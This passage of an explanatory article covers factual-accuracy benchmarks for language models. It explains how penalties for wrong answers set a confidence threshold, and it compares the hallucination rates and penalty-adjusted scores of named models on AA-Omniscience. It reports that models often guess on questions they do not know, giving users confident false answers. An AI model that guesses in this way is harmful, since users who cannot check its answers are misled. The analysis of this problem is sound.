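A penalty works as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Allowing the model to decline removes the requirement to label every input, so it can avoid errors on facts it has not learned, but learning those facts still takes the same number of examples.

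### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions about subjects such as law, health, business and software. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, and a model can expect to gain from answering only when its confidence is above 50%. At the benchmark's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

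The firm also reports what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate in autumn 2026, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Other models lead in the share of questions answered correctly, with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra the top two by mid-November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

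The published scores imply a much higher hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1, which had the most correct answers in the same results as the two Gemini models. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a main score of 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. That is roughly 70% of the questions it failed, so a model can know a great deal and still guess often. Gemini 4 Carbon's main score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Which of the two models comes out ahead depends on the penalty:

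| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold t | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 18 | −130 |

The two models swap places when the penalty for a wrong answer is about half a point. The table is calculated as if both models would give the same answers whatever the penalty, which is unfair to a model that would decline more often if told that wrong answers lose points. It still shows how large a difference right-or-wrong scoring can hide. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but a user who could not check the answers would have received more than four times as many false ones from it as from the other model.

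A model can have a low rate without knowing much. One that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and in an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The rates also cover different questions for each model. If a model answers two thirds of the questions correctly, its rate is based only on the remaining third, which are probably the hardest.

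A model can have a high hallucination rate without answering questions it should decline. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and knows it. Under the benchmark's main score, it should answer them all, and it will get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a score of about 20. Its hallucination rate is then 100%, because it never declines. Some wrong answers may also come from errors in the training text that the model learned as facts, rather than from guessing. To separate these causes, testers would have to record the model's confidence in each answer or repeat the questions with different stated thresholds.
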